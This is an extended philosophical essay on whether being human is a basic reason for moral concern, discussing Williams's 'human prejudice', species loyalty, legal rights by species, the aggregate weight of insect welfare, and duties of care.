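None of the five principles makes being human a basic reason for concern, but all of them give moral status to an ordinary adult human and to the friendly alien. People who hold different principles will therefore seldom notice, in dealings between ordinary adults, that they disagree about who matters. But suppose the fire has trapped a dog and a non-sentient artificial agent, and the passer-by can rescue only one. Singer would save the dog. A strict Kantian who accepted the argument of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would save the agent, and would think that only the agent had any claim to rescue.

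## Arguments for treating concern for humans as basic

In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams observed that if we hear there are human beings inside a burning building, that fact alone is enough for us to send all the help we can. Under each of the wider principles compared above, rescuers would need to know more about the individuals inside than their species. *Science and Speciesism* lists Williams among the minority of ethicists who have explicitly defended speciesism, though he preferred to call the attitude humanism.

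Defenders of the human-centred view may be making claims of very different strength:

- Only humans count. An animal's pain matters only if it affects a human life.
- Humans count more. An animal's pain matters in itself, but less than an equal human pain, and this is true for every moral agent.
- Humans may favour humans. People may give extra weight to their own species, as parents do to their own children, and other species may do the same.

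The last two claims differ in what they imply for a Martian firefighter. If humans count more, the Martian should save a human before a fellow Martian, but if humans merely may favour humans, the Martian may save the fellow Martian first. Most of the arguments below support only the weakest claim, that humans may favour humans.

### No cosmic point of view

Williams began with the Renaissance, when Petrarch and his followers celebrated human beings as splendid and Martin Luther thought them hideously fallen. Both sides believed that the state of humanity mattered to the universe because it mattered to God. Williams suspected a similar belief in Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how small the Earth is and how short human life is. Someone who finds us cosmically insignificant still assumes a scale of cosmic importance and puts us near the bottom. Williams denied that there is any such scale, so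 on his view it is as mistaken to call humans cosmically insignificant as to call them cosmically important.

The rest of his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is important from a cosmic point of view, because there is no such point of view.
2. Things can therefore be important only from the point of view of beings who value them.
3. From our point of view, "it's a human being" is a reason for concern, and we don't rely on a further reason to support it.
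4. The properties that critics prefer, such as rationality or sentience, also matter only from some point of view.
5. The critics' reasons therefore have no firmer foundation than ours, and the lack of a further reason is no objection to caring about humans as such.

Williams found it unsurprising that human beings often have values that refer to humans, but he did not conclude that humans must matter most just because they do all the valuing. He also thought that people who favour humans need only think that humans are more important to us, not that humans are more important, period.

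### "It's a human being" as a reason

Critics reply that "it's a human being" is no reason without something to back it up, just as "he's white" is no reason to give someone a job. Williams answered by describing how racists have argued. At first they simply discriminated, and like-minded companions didn't ask why. When they had to justify themselves, they rarely just repeated that their victims were black. They made claims about intelligence or moral character that were relevant to jobs and votes but false. People believed these claims because they helped to keep the system going. People who favour humans do so openly, for example when they speak of human rights, and don't seem to need claims of this kind.

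People who derive concern for humans from a more general principle could cite language, culture and technology, which no other animal has developed nearly as far. Williams doubted that these differences explain why we eat other animals and not each other, or why we may use insecticides. The diversification of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution. Anyone who says that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for insects to flourish has returned to the idea that some things are more important on a cosmic scale.

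Williams conceded that the attitude could still be a prejudice. Critics can say that a preference nobody can support with reasons is an especially deep prejudice.

It is also doubtful that being human is what moves the rescuers in his example. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, find it much less plausible that we would send all the help we could if the people in the building were permanently unconscious. They also imagine a fire with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person in another. They think a rescuer with time to save only one must save the extraterrestrial.

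People who hear "human beings" naturally imagine people who are awake and frightened, so their reaction does not reveal which feature they care about. But being human may still count for something. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that some people would still want to send some help to the unconscious humans in the new cases. Most participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies also put a human before a mentally more advanced chimpanzee. Many people therefore seem to treat being human as a reason to help, though it may be a weaker reason than Williams's example suggests.

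Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, has argued that our practices reveal what we value. When doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of people with very severe brain damage, he thinks, they show that we value persons and not human life as such. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that removing a feeding tube is not clear evidence that nobody values the patient's life, and that if practices count as evidence, many of them favour Williams. The philosopher Cora Diamond pointed out that we don't eat our dead, who can neither feel nor reason. McMahan admitted in *Our Fellow Creatures* that moral individualists would find it hard to justify this difference in how we treat humans and animals. He asked whether this counts against moral individualism or against the practice. A third possibility is that respect for a corpse is really respect for the person who died.

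### Whether the critics' properties need a justification too

Williams then asked why the properties that critics prefer should matter. Singer, for example, thinks that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because persons have capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. One answer is that we esteem these capacities and want them to develop. Williams agreed, but pointed out that we also attach importance to being human. Another answer is that the world is simply better for containing rational beings, but this implies that our favourite properties are "being cheered on by the universe".

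Savulescu thinks a simpler answer is that pain is bad, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not anyone disapproves of pain. He objects that on Williams's account, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them.

This is partly a dispute about what reasons are. Williams, an internalist, held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. Externalists such as Savulescu think that people can have a reason to do something even if no such deliberation would lead them to do it. Grau objects that Savulescu oversimplifies internalism. Williams counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion among a person's motivations, and he thought that imagination could change them, so an indifferent parent may well have a reason to care. Grau adds that externalism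 would not settle the matter, since there might be an external reason to care about human beings as such. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

Grau is right about this, but externalism would still weaken Williams's argument. If some reasons hold whatever our motivations are, critics can argue that their reasons are better than his, rather than accept that the two are equally good. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, offers them a way to do so. Some non-humans clearly have interests, but nothing that lacks consciousness clearly has any. Drawing the moral line at sentience therefore excludes nothing that clearly has interests, while drawing it at humanity excludes many beings that do.

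Kagan is less confident about sentience. In a passage that BioEdge (2025) quotes, he concedes that a moral line there seems to rest on intuition alone. He also points out that Singer declares that "pain is pain" without arguing for it. Lee's contrast is strong evidence against the claim that only humans count. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that humans count more, because people who hold that view already consider animals' interests and disagree only about how much weight to give them.

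Even if Williams's argument succeeds, it only defends people who already care about humans as such, however strong their version of the view, against the charge that their concern is groundless. It doesn't give anyone else a reason to share that concern. Grau thinks Williams would have no real quarrel with someone who valued sentience and rationality but not humanity, and would say only that this person's values had no firmer foundation than Williams's own.

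### The ideal observer

Many utilitarians think about impartiality by asking what an ideal observer would want. In the simple version that Williams discusses, the observer knows about all the suffering in the world, feels all of it equally and wants as little of it as possible. Utilitarians use the observer to correct for human sympathy, which weakens with distance in space, kinship or species.

One of Williams's objections is that the observer's view suggests we should police nature, since much of the suffering the observer sees comes from animals harming each other. Utilitarians usually answer that we have better uses for our time. Williams thought this was a weak excuse that stood in for a more basic reaction, that there is something crazy about the idea. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, came close to accepting the idea when he wrote in the *New York Times* that he was inclined to think we have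 reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

Williams's more fundamental objection was that people who use this model have never seriously imagined being the observer. Feeling every creature's suffering as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare". He thought that if we grasped what the observer takes on and let it guide us, we would annihilate the planet if we could. He concluded that our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our sanity, and that calling it a prejudice is a mistake.

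Singer and Savulescu replied that Williams had attacked only negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering without also trying to increase happiness. Singer has never held that view. An observer who felt everyone's pleasures as well as their suffering would want to destroy the planet only if the bad outweighed the good, and Singer thought that only an extreme pessimist would assume that it does.

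Grau doubts that the pleasures would be much consolation. He compares the case to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a world where everyone is happy in the end, if doing so required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. Grau admits that declining to create a world is different from destroying one. But he thinks that seriously taking on so much suffering might be more than any sane and decent person could bear, even one who also knew about all the joy.

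An overwhelmed witness is not necessarily a good judge, even if Grau is right about how a person would react. A surgeon who felt every incision would stop operating, and the patients would be worse off. Utilitarians can treat the observer as a way of giving every interest its proper weight, which doesn't require anyone to feel all the pain at once. Savulescu cites Singer as someone who tries, imperfectly, to care about all suffering. Grau correctly answers that accepting a duty to care equally is not the same as caring equally, but accepting the duty may be enough for deciding what to do.

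Nobody can care equally about every human being, so the limits of sympathy justify favouring friends and family at least as well as they justify favouring humans. Williams rejected the claim that only humans count. He thought that we have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals, and he cited the dictionary definition of "humane", which includes compassion for them.

### The benevolent aliens

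Williams ended with visitors from space who, unlike animals, could argue with us. If they wanted to eat us, we would defend ourselves without debating anyone's rights. He therefore imagined a harder case, in which the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much "species-self-assertion" or cultural independence causes instability, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

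Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and the utilitarians to collaborate. The resisters would use slogans like "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists might defend Basque culture against assimilation. Their motive would be loyalty to their species. Williams claimed that this loyalty is an ethical concept we already have, and it explains why we give humans special consideration. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature we know of can appeal to its own species membership in reply.

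Williams then supposed that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He did not say that the collaborators would have to agree, but he could not see how they could be sure that their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. At that point, he thought, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

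Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find no alternative to removing us, but he would side with the judge if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu replied that people might have enough reason to resist out of self-interest, even against their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone with universal principles could justify resistance morally. Singer does face that question, and Grau admires his candour. Singer regards his answer as courageous, but others will see it as proof that his principle is wrong.

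Some moral grounds for resisting the aliens don't depend on loyalty to our species. A Kantian would object to aliens altering people's minds without their consent, and would object just as strongly to humans doing this to Martians. Williams himself noted that principles we shared with the aliens might not favour the humans who collaborate with them, since the two species might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart. To test whether loyalty alone justifies resistance, one would have to imagine aliens who ask for our consent and violate nobody's rights, and resisting them would be much less obviously justified.

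The story shows that people can understand and act on loyalty to their species, but not that this loyalty is good. Williams acknowledged that lies and violence often accompany group loyalties. The loyalty also supports only the claim that humans may favour humans. The aliens could be equally loyal to their own kind, and because Williams rejected the idea that humans have cosmic importance, he could not say that the aliens were overlooking how much humans really matter.

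It is also unclear whether this kind of concern is basic. Someone who says that every being may favour its own species is deriving concern for humans from a general principle. Williams could answer that nobody consults this principle and that people respond directly to the thought that someone is "one of us", in which case concern for humans could be basic. But a defender who gives this answer can't also justify the concern by comparing it to love for one's family, because that comparison relies on a general principle about loyalty.

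### Why not race?

If being "one of us" is a reason to favour a species, a racist can ask why it isn't also a reason to favour a race. Williams pointed out that racists usually offer rationalisations, while people who favour humans usually don't. Savulescu replied that this could easily have been otherwise. Racists could treat race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been different. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't solve the problem. A racist who offers no rationalisations is no better than one who does, so the rationalisations can't be what makes racism wrong.

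Williams also noted that the only question for us about animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves and demand a justification. Animals will never do this, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. The difference is real, but it lies in the ability to argue and understand reasons, which makes it closer to Kant's principle than to loyalty. Williams accepted that intelligent aliens would have this ability too. Infants and some adults with severe impairments lack it, and they are among the humans that an appeal to species can most easily protect.

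In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan grants for the sake of argument that sharing a species is a special relationship, but he thinks it is a very weak one. Parents have a much stronger reason to help their own child than to help a stranger. A citizen's reason to help a fellow citizen is not much stronger than the reason to help a foreigner. He places shared species at the weak end of this range, together with shared race.

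McMahan adds that special relationships strengthen our reasons to help people much more than our reasons not to harm them. It would be absurd to think that killing a stranger is much easier to justify than killing one's own child. So even if loyalty allows us to rescue a human before an equally intelligent animal, it does not allow us to torment or kill the animal for our own benefit. McMahan had long assumed that Williams must have good arguments for eating meat, and he found the essay a "profound disappointment".

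McMahan's objection limits what loyalty can justify, but Williams's defenders can accept much of it. Williams conceded that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies toward animals. Grau finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling but still thinks being human can matter morally.

The defenders have to explain why race gives people no reason for partiality. Pugh and colleagues imagine someone at a pier who can save either one drowning person or two others. Saving the one may be permissible if he is the rescuer's brother, but merely belonging to the same race does not justify it. They consider John Cottingham's proposal that a form of partiality is justified only if it has a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Cottingham says that, on the available evidence, people have better opportunities to flourish without racial partiality. But his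 proposal implies that racism would be acceptable in a society where it made people better off.

Pugh and colleagues suggest that the human species has a shared history worth valuing. Only humans took part in the biological and cultural history that produced the capacities that separate us from other animals. This might permit a rescuer to save a human before an equally capable extraterrestrial, though only after meeting the more stringent duties we owe to persons of every species. On this account, concern for humans as such is a derived value, because it rests on the value of their shared history. The account also raises a problem about race, since smaller groups have shared histories too, and Thomas Hurka has used shared history to defend partiality toward one's nation. Pugh and colleagues admit that their account needs further defence, and that if it fails, partiality for humanity may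 be no better than racism.

Williams could reply that justifications have to stop somewhere, so we should test a basic reason by whether people would still accept it if they understood how they came to hold it. He thought racist beliefs failed this test because people held them to support the racist system. Someone who cares about a stranger in a coma gains nothing by it, but people who discount the pain of the animals they eat benefit from doing so. "She's human" is therefore easier to defend as a reason to care about someone than "it's not human" is as a reason to care less. The two reasons lead to the same choice when a rescuer can save either a human or an animal, but not on a farm, where only the animals' lives are at stake.

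### What counts as human

Savulescu also objects that species is arbitrary. Biologists define it by traits such as chromosomes and the ability to interbreed, which have no moral importance in themselves. He imagines discovering that half of all humans are based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, and he infers that species membership does not matter to us.

Grau replies that the everyday concept of a human being is the one that matters, and people had it long before they knew about genes. Diamond and the philosopher Raimond Gaita have defended similar views. Grau thinks we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, so the example shows only that the scientific concept does not matter morally.

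Williams also thought that an embryo can be biologically human without yet being a human being. He recalled Jonathan Glover's remark to an opponent of abortion that the man would have a complaint if someone promised him a chicken dinner and served him an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

The everyday concept of a human being makes the human-centred view more plausible, but also harder to separate from its rivals. If the silicon neighbours are human because they live among us and share our way of life, the teacher from Mars might be human too, and the special concern that defenders base on species would instead be based on a shared way of life. McMahan argues in *Our Fellow Creatures* that a special human form of life can't justify treating animals worse than humans whose psychological capacities and potential are no higher.

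### Human nature as a source of reasons

One can also defend concern for humans as such through a theory of moral knowledge. In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), Kieran Setiya argues that if there is objective ethical knowledge, its source is human nature. If so, sound moral reasoning for humans need not be something every intelligent being would accept, and it might include a basic concern for other humans, whatever their abilities. Setiya later defended the moral importance of being human in his essay "Humanism" (2018).

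An argument of this kind would make concern for humans more than a matter of taste, because humans who lacked it would be making a mistake. But it would not show that every being should give humans more weight, since beings with a different nature might have different reasons. Its defenders would also have to explain which human dispositions are a guide to what is right. Humans are disposed to favour their own tribe as well as their own species, and if defenders trust only the second disposition, they need a reason that does not assume that humans matter as such.

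### Legal rights by species

The legal scholar Raffael Fasel gives species a basic role in law but does not argue that it has one in morality. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2025) proposes that legal systems grant animals fundamental rights based on their species rather than their individual capacities. He contrasts this with a "meritocracy", which gives individuals rights based on their capacities and interests and so endangers the most vulnerable humans. He also contrasts it with an "aristocracy", which protects all humans equally but gives other animals none of these rights, although many of them have similar interests. Fasel would keep equal rights for all humans and extend rights to other species.

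Fasel calls the task of including animals without undermining human equality "Salaville's Challenge", after Jean-Baptiste Salaville, who took part in an eighteenth-century French debate on the subject. He doubts that theories based on sentience can meet it in a way that satisfies many supporters of human rights, because such theories exclude humans who are not sentient. He also thinks that their advocates have not done enough to show that sentience is something a being either has or lacks. If sentience comes in degrees, it seems a poor foundation for equal rights.

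*In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane, 2026) answers that sentience can work as an entry condition. Every being that can experience its life joins the "rights club" as an equal member, however much or little it can experience. Cochrane thinks species is no better a basis for rights than having green eyes. He accepts that his theory gives no fundamental rights to humans who have permanently lost consciousness, but he thinks there are very few of them. Most comas are temporary, and brain scans suggest that some patients diagnosed as being in a permanent vegetative state are still aware. Families' interests and wider social values would limit what anyone could do to the remaining patients.

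This protects the patients, but mainly for the sake of other people, so it will not satisfy those who think every human has a claim of their own. Cochrane objects that if species membership were enough for full rights, a human embryo would have them. Fasel could avoid this objection by adopting Williams's distinction between a human embryo and a human being.

Much of the disagreement is about strategy. Fasel thinks the law must at least partly reflect what a community values. In the IACL-AIDC Blog's *More Equal Than Others*, he describes Cochrane's theory as one of the most attractive arguments for including animals, but doubts it will win over worried critics in the short run. Cochrane agrees that a full system of sentient rights would fail if a government introduced it today, and treats it as an ideal to work toward. He points out that animals' interests already limit human freedom in some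 places. Britain, for example, banned bear-baiting in 1835.

Fasel denies that his approach puts humans first, although his book discusses how states could give human rights temporary priority. His proposal is incompatible with the claim that only humans count, and it does not imply that humans count more. It supports a legal rule that protects every human regardless of ability. Someone who believes in a wider principle could also accept that rule for practical reasons, as Kagan does with moral rules. Lawmakers would still have to choose which other species to protect. A parliament that gave rights to chimpanzees but not to tapeworms would need to explain the difference, and it would probably cite what chimpanzees can feel and do.

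## Applying a wider principle to beings alive now

A parliament that gave animals rights according to what they can feel would eventually have to consider insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, explain why this could go badly for humans. They combine familiar moral principles with scientific claims that many researchers take seriously, and in each case human interests may come second. One argument starts from sentience:

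1. The concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences.
2. Many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for such experiences.
3. There are about 10¹⁹ insects.
4. Therefore, the interests of all insects together far outweigh the interests of all humans.

The other starts from rational agency:

1. Beings that can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights.
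2. AI systems will soon be able to do this.
3. Therefore, AI systems will soon deserve at least equal rights.

Classical utilitarians accept something like the moral premise about sentience. Contract theorists and deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rights, accept something like the moral premise about agency. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong claim only that the factual premises are not unreasonable.

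The argument from agency gives AI systems only the same standing as humans, but humans could still lose out if the systems were numerous and wanted different things. If each had one vote, twelve billion AI systems would outvote eight billion humans on every question that divided the two groups. They could not vote to kill humans for spare parts, though, because equal rights also protect minorities. Adding up welfare gives minorities no such protection, and humans are already a minority because insects outnumber us.

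### The insect sum

If each of 10¹⁹ insects has a millionth of a human's capacity for feeling, together they have as much as ten trillion humans:

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³

About 8 billion humans are alive, so the insects outweigh us by about 1,250 to 1.

The figure of one millionth is an assumption, but we can check it roughly by comparing neuron counts. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, writes in *Moral Circle Explosion* that insects have hundreds of thousands of neurons each. A human brain has about 86 billion, so the ratio is a few millionths. But Sebo also says in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023) that the capacity for welfare is unlikely to be a simple function of neuron counts. If an insect had only a billionth of our capacity, the two totals would be nearly equal.

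Insects may also feel nothing. If the chance that they are sentient is 10%, their expected total falls to 10¹², which is still 125 times humanity's. But the 10% applies to all insects together, so there would be a 90% chance that nothing we did for their sake helped anyone.

A precautionary principle might require us to ignore the discount and treat insects as sentient, which would bring back the ratio of 1,250 to 1. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong distinguish this from ordinary expected-value reasoning, which supports giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 would take a precautionary principle, because the expected loss is only 5.

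Someone who thinks humans count more could multiply human welfare by an extra factor. The table gives the balance for several factors, assuming each insect has a millionth of our capacity if it is sentient.

| Extra weight for human welfare | Insects certainly sentient | 10% chance that insects are sentient |
|---|---|---|
| None | Insects, 1,250 to 1 | Insects, 125 to 1 |
| 10 times | Insects, 125 to 1 | Insects, 12.5 to 1 |
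| 100 times | Insects, 12.5 to 1 | Insects, 1.25 to 1 |
| 1,250 times | Equal | Humans, 10 to 1 |
| 10,000 times | Humans, 8 to 1 | Humans, 80 to 1 |

The result reverses only if human welfare counts more than 1,250 times as much as an equal amount of insect welfare, or more than 125 times if we allow for the doubt about sentience. Saying that humans matter "somewhat more" is not enough. Someone who chose a factor of 10,000 only because it puts humans first would no longer be deriving their concern for humans from sentience.

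Kagan's hierarchy offers a way to derive such a factor. As Sebo points out, Kagan counts capacity twice, since a being with a richer mind has more welfare at stake and each unit of its welfare also matters more. If status fell in exact proportion to capacity, each insect would count for a millionth of a millionth of a human. All insects together would then count for 10 million humans, and humanity would outweigh them by 800 to 1. Kagan prefers a few broad levels of status to exact proportions, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect of a double discount can be.

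The totals do not settle particular cases. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for ten people, or for one if the chance that ants are sentient is 10%. But if the neighbour would have lived for another forty years and the ants for one, the colony loses only a quarter as much life as the neighbour, even if ants are certainly sentient. A colony more than four times as large would lose more than the neighbour.

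### Sebo's reasons for still helping humans

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo takes seriously some views even less favourable to humans. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he thinks each of the following has a real chance of being correct: insects matter morally, every being that matters has an equal stake in life, the welfare of different individuals adds up, and equal interests count equally across species and time. If all four are correct, we should save two ants before one human stranger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that even if each view is worth taking seriously, the combination may not be.

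Sebo reaches a similar result from classical utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain. On that view, we should choose a population of ants over a population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. He calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", a pun on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" about human populations.

He also describes "Pascal's bugging", in which the number of beings is large enough to make up for the tiny chance that they feel anything. Suppose there are 10³⁰ microbes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a billionth of our capacity for welfare. Their expected total is 10¹² human equivalents, so they outweigh humanity by 125 to 1, the same ratio as for insects with a 10% chance of sentience. One could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, but the insect result would remain because 10% is not very small.

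Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, but he gives reasons why they may not have to act on them soon. We know much more about how to improve human lives than insect lives. Many small animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so it is hard to ensure that their lives are good on balance. And what happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the distant future and how well they live.

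He applies this to climate change. A warmer world may contain more small animals and fewer large ones. This could increase total welfare for a while if the small animals' lives are good on balance, or reduce it if their lives are bad. The effects on humans might be a small part of the total in either case. But climate change also makes humanity less likely to survive to help anyone later, so a utilitarian could agree with common sense that it is bad, though for an unusual reason.

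These limits follow from Sebo's principle, because utilitarians judge actions by what they can achieve. Human welfare is still a terminal value on this view, but the limits give it priority only instrumentally, for as long as helping humans is the best way to help everyone. Sebo accepts this, and expects that the best future population will probably consist of either many more beings much smaller than us or fewer beings much larger than us.

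*The Moral Circle* adds that we may favour people who are close to us or whom we have harmed, and that we have to look after ourselves if we are to keep helping others. Sebo thinks our species is at an early stage of its education and may therefore put itself first to some extent. For now he recommends policies that benefit both humans and other beings, such as ending factory farming and developing AI cautiously. He thinks we might later have to spend most of our resources on non-humans.

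Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that this advice goes as far as his premises require. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they ask, why should we assume that our own needs come first? They compare the advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. The comparison is unfair to the argument about self-care, since exhausted people can't help others, but it is fairer to the argument about relationships. A special tie may justify saving your sister before an anthill, but it gives you no reason to save a stranger from another country first, and if the ants live in your garden, you may have closer ties to them than to the stranger.

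### Birch's citizens' panels

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, a summary of his 2024 book, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, suggests asking whether a being is a "sentience candidate" instead of whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a being that has a realistic possibility of sentience and that we know enough about to design precautions. He counts all adult insects as candidates because they have a brain region called the central complex. This region is not fully developed in insect larvae, so for them he recommends only further investigation.

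Birch holds that we should not cause gratuitous suffering. Suffering is gratuitous if we cause it through an activity we can't defend, or if we fail to take precautions proportionate to the risk. He would have panels of 150 to 450 citizens decide what is proportionate. They would hear from experts and ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

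Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think Birch's principles depend almost entirely on the word "proportionate". No ordinary panel would demolish London to save the insects and other animals that the city kills every year, but the principles do not explain why that would be out of proportion. If each species had representatives according to its numbers, its capacity for feeling and the chance that it is sentient, insects would have about a hundred times as many as humans. They imagine a bolder version of Birch who keeps his principles, concludes that human panels are bound to violate them, and gives human interests much less priority.

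This objection applies less to Birch than to Sebo. Birch's principle included proportionality from the start, and it does not tell us to maximise total welfare. It concerns suffering that we cause, so it gives nobody a duty to rescue insects from one another. Democracies also do not normally give more representatives to groups that feel more. Birch wants policies that people with very different moral views can accept, and letting citizens decide is a reasonable way to find them.

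But a fair procedure can still produce a wrong result. The panels would favour humans because their members are human, and no principle about sentience supports that. Birch would allow panels to include representatives of animals' interests, but would not require it. Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, worries that seeking agreement among people who disagree so deeply will produce only minimal protection for animals. The critics all think the method requires less than the underlying principle would.

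### Refusing to add interests up

The insect sum depends on aggregation. Someone who rejects aggregation can compare claims one at a time. On that view, you should save your neighbour however many ants are on the other track, even if humans get no extra weight, because your neighbour would lose a whole human life and no ant would lose more than a tiny fraction of that.

On a strict version of this view, it is hard to explain why we should save five people rather than one, because none of the five has a stronger claim than the one does. A milder version adds up claims only when they are similar in strength, so five human lives outweigh one. It prevents any number of ants from outweighing a human only if an ant's claim is much weaker than a human's. If every being has an equal stake in life, as Sebo thinks possible, then an ant's claim is as strong as a person's, and ten million ants would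 outweigh one person.

The refusal to add can also work against humans. Suppose that killing one mosquito reduces a child's risk of dying from malaria by one in a hundred million. If the mosquito's life matters a millionth as much as the child's, the mosquito stands to lose a hundred times more than the child can expect to gain. The case for killing mosquitoes depends on adding the small risks that millions of them create. One could instead compare each mosquito with the child who will die if nobody acts, but killing any one mosquito would probably not save that child.

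This problem is worst for people who believe animals have rights. Birch (2026), in *Ethics for a large sentient world*, calls it the "insect challenge". He thinks sentience gives a being a right not to suffer harm for trivial human interests. The evidence that insects are sentient is growing. Bees groom an antenna after a hot probe touches it. When researchers edited the genes of fruit flies so that their mouths responded to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, flies reared on food containing it starved. If insects have strong individual rights, we violate them whenever we spray crops or hang insecticide-treated nets over children's beds.

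Birch finds the obvious answers unattractive. If strong rights require a sense of one's own future, chickens and pigs might not have them either. Rights could instead depend on relationships, but it is hard to see why harming a sentient being should be acceptable merely because we have no relationship with it. If almost any human interest could override an insect's rights, they would be rights in name only. If we fully respected insects' rights, we would have to give up mosquito nets, and more children would die.

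### Duties of care

Birch looks for an alternative in articles that Mahatma Gandhi wrote in 1926 about *ahimsa*, or nonviolence. A mill owner in Ahmedabad had about sixty stray dogs on his property. Some had rabies, and he could not reliably tell which. Gandhi said the owner could kill all of them. Gandhi reasoned that a duty to care for particular individuals, including oneself, can override the duty not to harm. It does so only when the harm is unavoidable and as small as possible, and when the person has thought carefully and tried every alternative.

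Gandhi applied nonviolence to all living things, but Birch considers a version limited to beings that are plausibly sentient. On this version, a child has no higher moral status than a mosquito. A parent may still kill mosquitoes to protect the child because the child is in the parent's care, and a dog's owner may kill fleas for the dog's sake. Numbers don't matter, so a parent may kill a million mosquitoes if there is no other way to protect the child. Someone who runs a slaughterhouse can't use the same defence by pointing to employees who need their wages, because a person committed to nonviolence would not have taken on that role.

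On this view, human priority is therefore derived from care, not from any human capacity. Humans have priority because most of the individuals in our care are human.

Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, objects that the same reasoning would let her kill a million children to save her own. Birch replies in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026) that Gandhi's commitment to nonviolence rules this out, because humans have so many peaceful ways to resolve conflicts with each other that we are unlikely ever to exhaust them. This is probably true in practice, but it protects the children only because an alternative is available. Pepper's point is that their rights should protect them even without one.

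Pepper would give insects strong rights and accept that these sometimes conflict with humans' rights. A vital human interest in health or food could then outweigh an insect's right, perhaps because death is a greater harm to a being with a more complex mind. We would still wrong the insect, and would owe it to insects to look for less harmful methods. Birch answers that one insect hardly ever threatens anyone's vital interests, so Pepper has to add up many small risks. He thinks a right that gives way to such a total does not really protect the individual. Pepper's view is easier to follow in practice than his, but it allows aggregation, which individual rights usually exclude.

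O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, argues that duties of care work only on a small scale. A farmer who kills insects to feed her children is acting on a duty to care for her children. It is less clear that she has such a duty to her whole village, and still less clear that she has one to thousands of strangers who might buy her grain. The same doubt applies to an aid worker who distributes malaria nets. Yet large organisations may be the only ones that can develop farming that harms no insects, such as sealed indoor farms. O'Brien suggests treating humanity as a single agent with a duty to care for all sentient beings. The farmer and the aid worker would then act on humanity's behalf.

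Birch largely accepts the objection about scale. Gandhi thought village life was morally best partly because people there care for those they know, and Birch finds this a "bitter pill" for anyone who lives in a modern economy. The theory also leaves some cases of human priority unexplained. A passer-by outside a burning building has no existing duty of care to the stranger inside, so the theory gives the passer-by no special permission to harm insects to save that stranger. O'Brien's proposal covers this case, but humanity would then have to care for the insects too, and we would again need to know how to weigh them against humans.

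In *The ‘insect challenge’*, Hurn and Badman-King (2026) would rather reduce harm than work out how to justify it. They studied Skanda Vale, a religious community in Wales that practises nonviolence but still treats its rescued animals for parasites. Birch points out that the community must have decided that some harms are worth causing. Anyone who promises to reduce harm "as far as possible" has to decide what makes a further reduction too burdensome, and that requires a view about how much insects matter.

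### Beings that would count for more than humans

Insects threaten human priority because there are so many of them. In 1974, Nozick described the opposite case, a single "utility monster" that gets far more welfare from resources than anyone else. If a loaf of bread gives each of us 1 unit of welfare and gives the monster 1,000, total welfare is greatest when the monster gets all the bread, even if we starve, as long as its gains exceed our losses.

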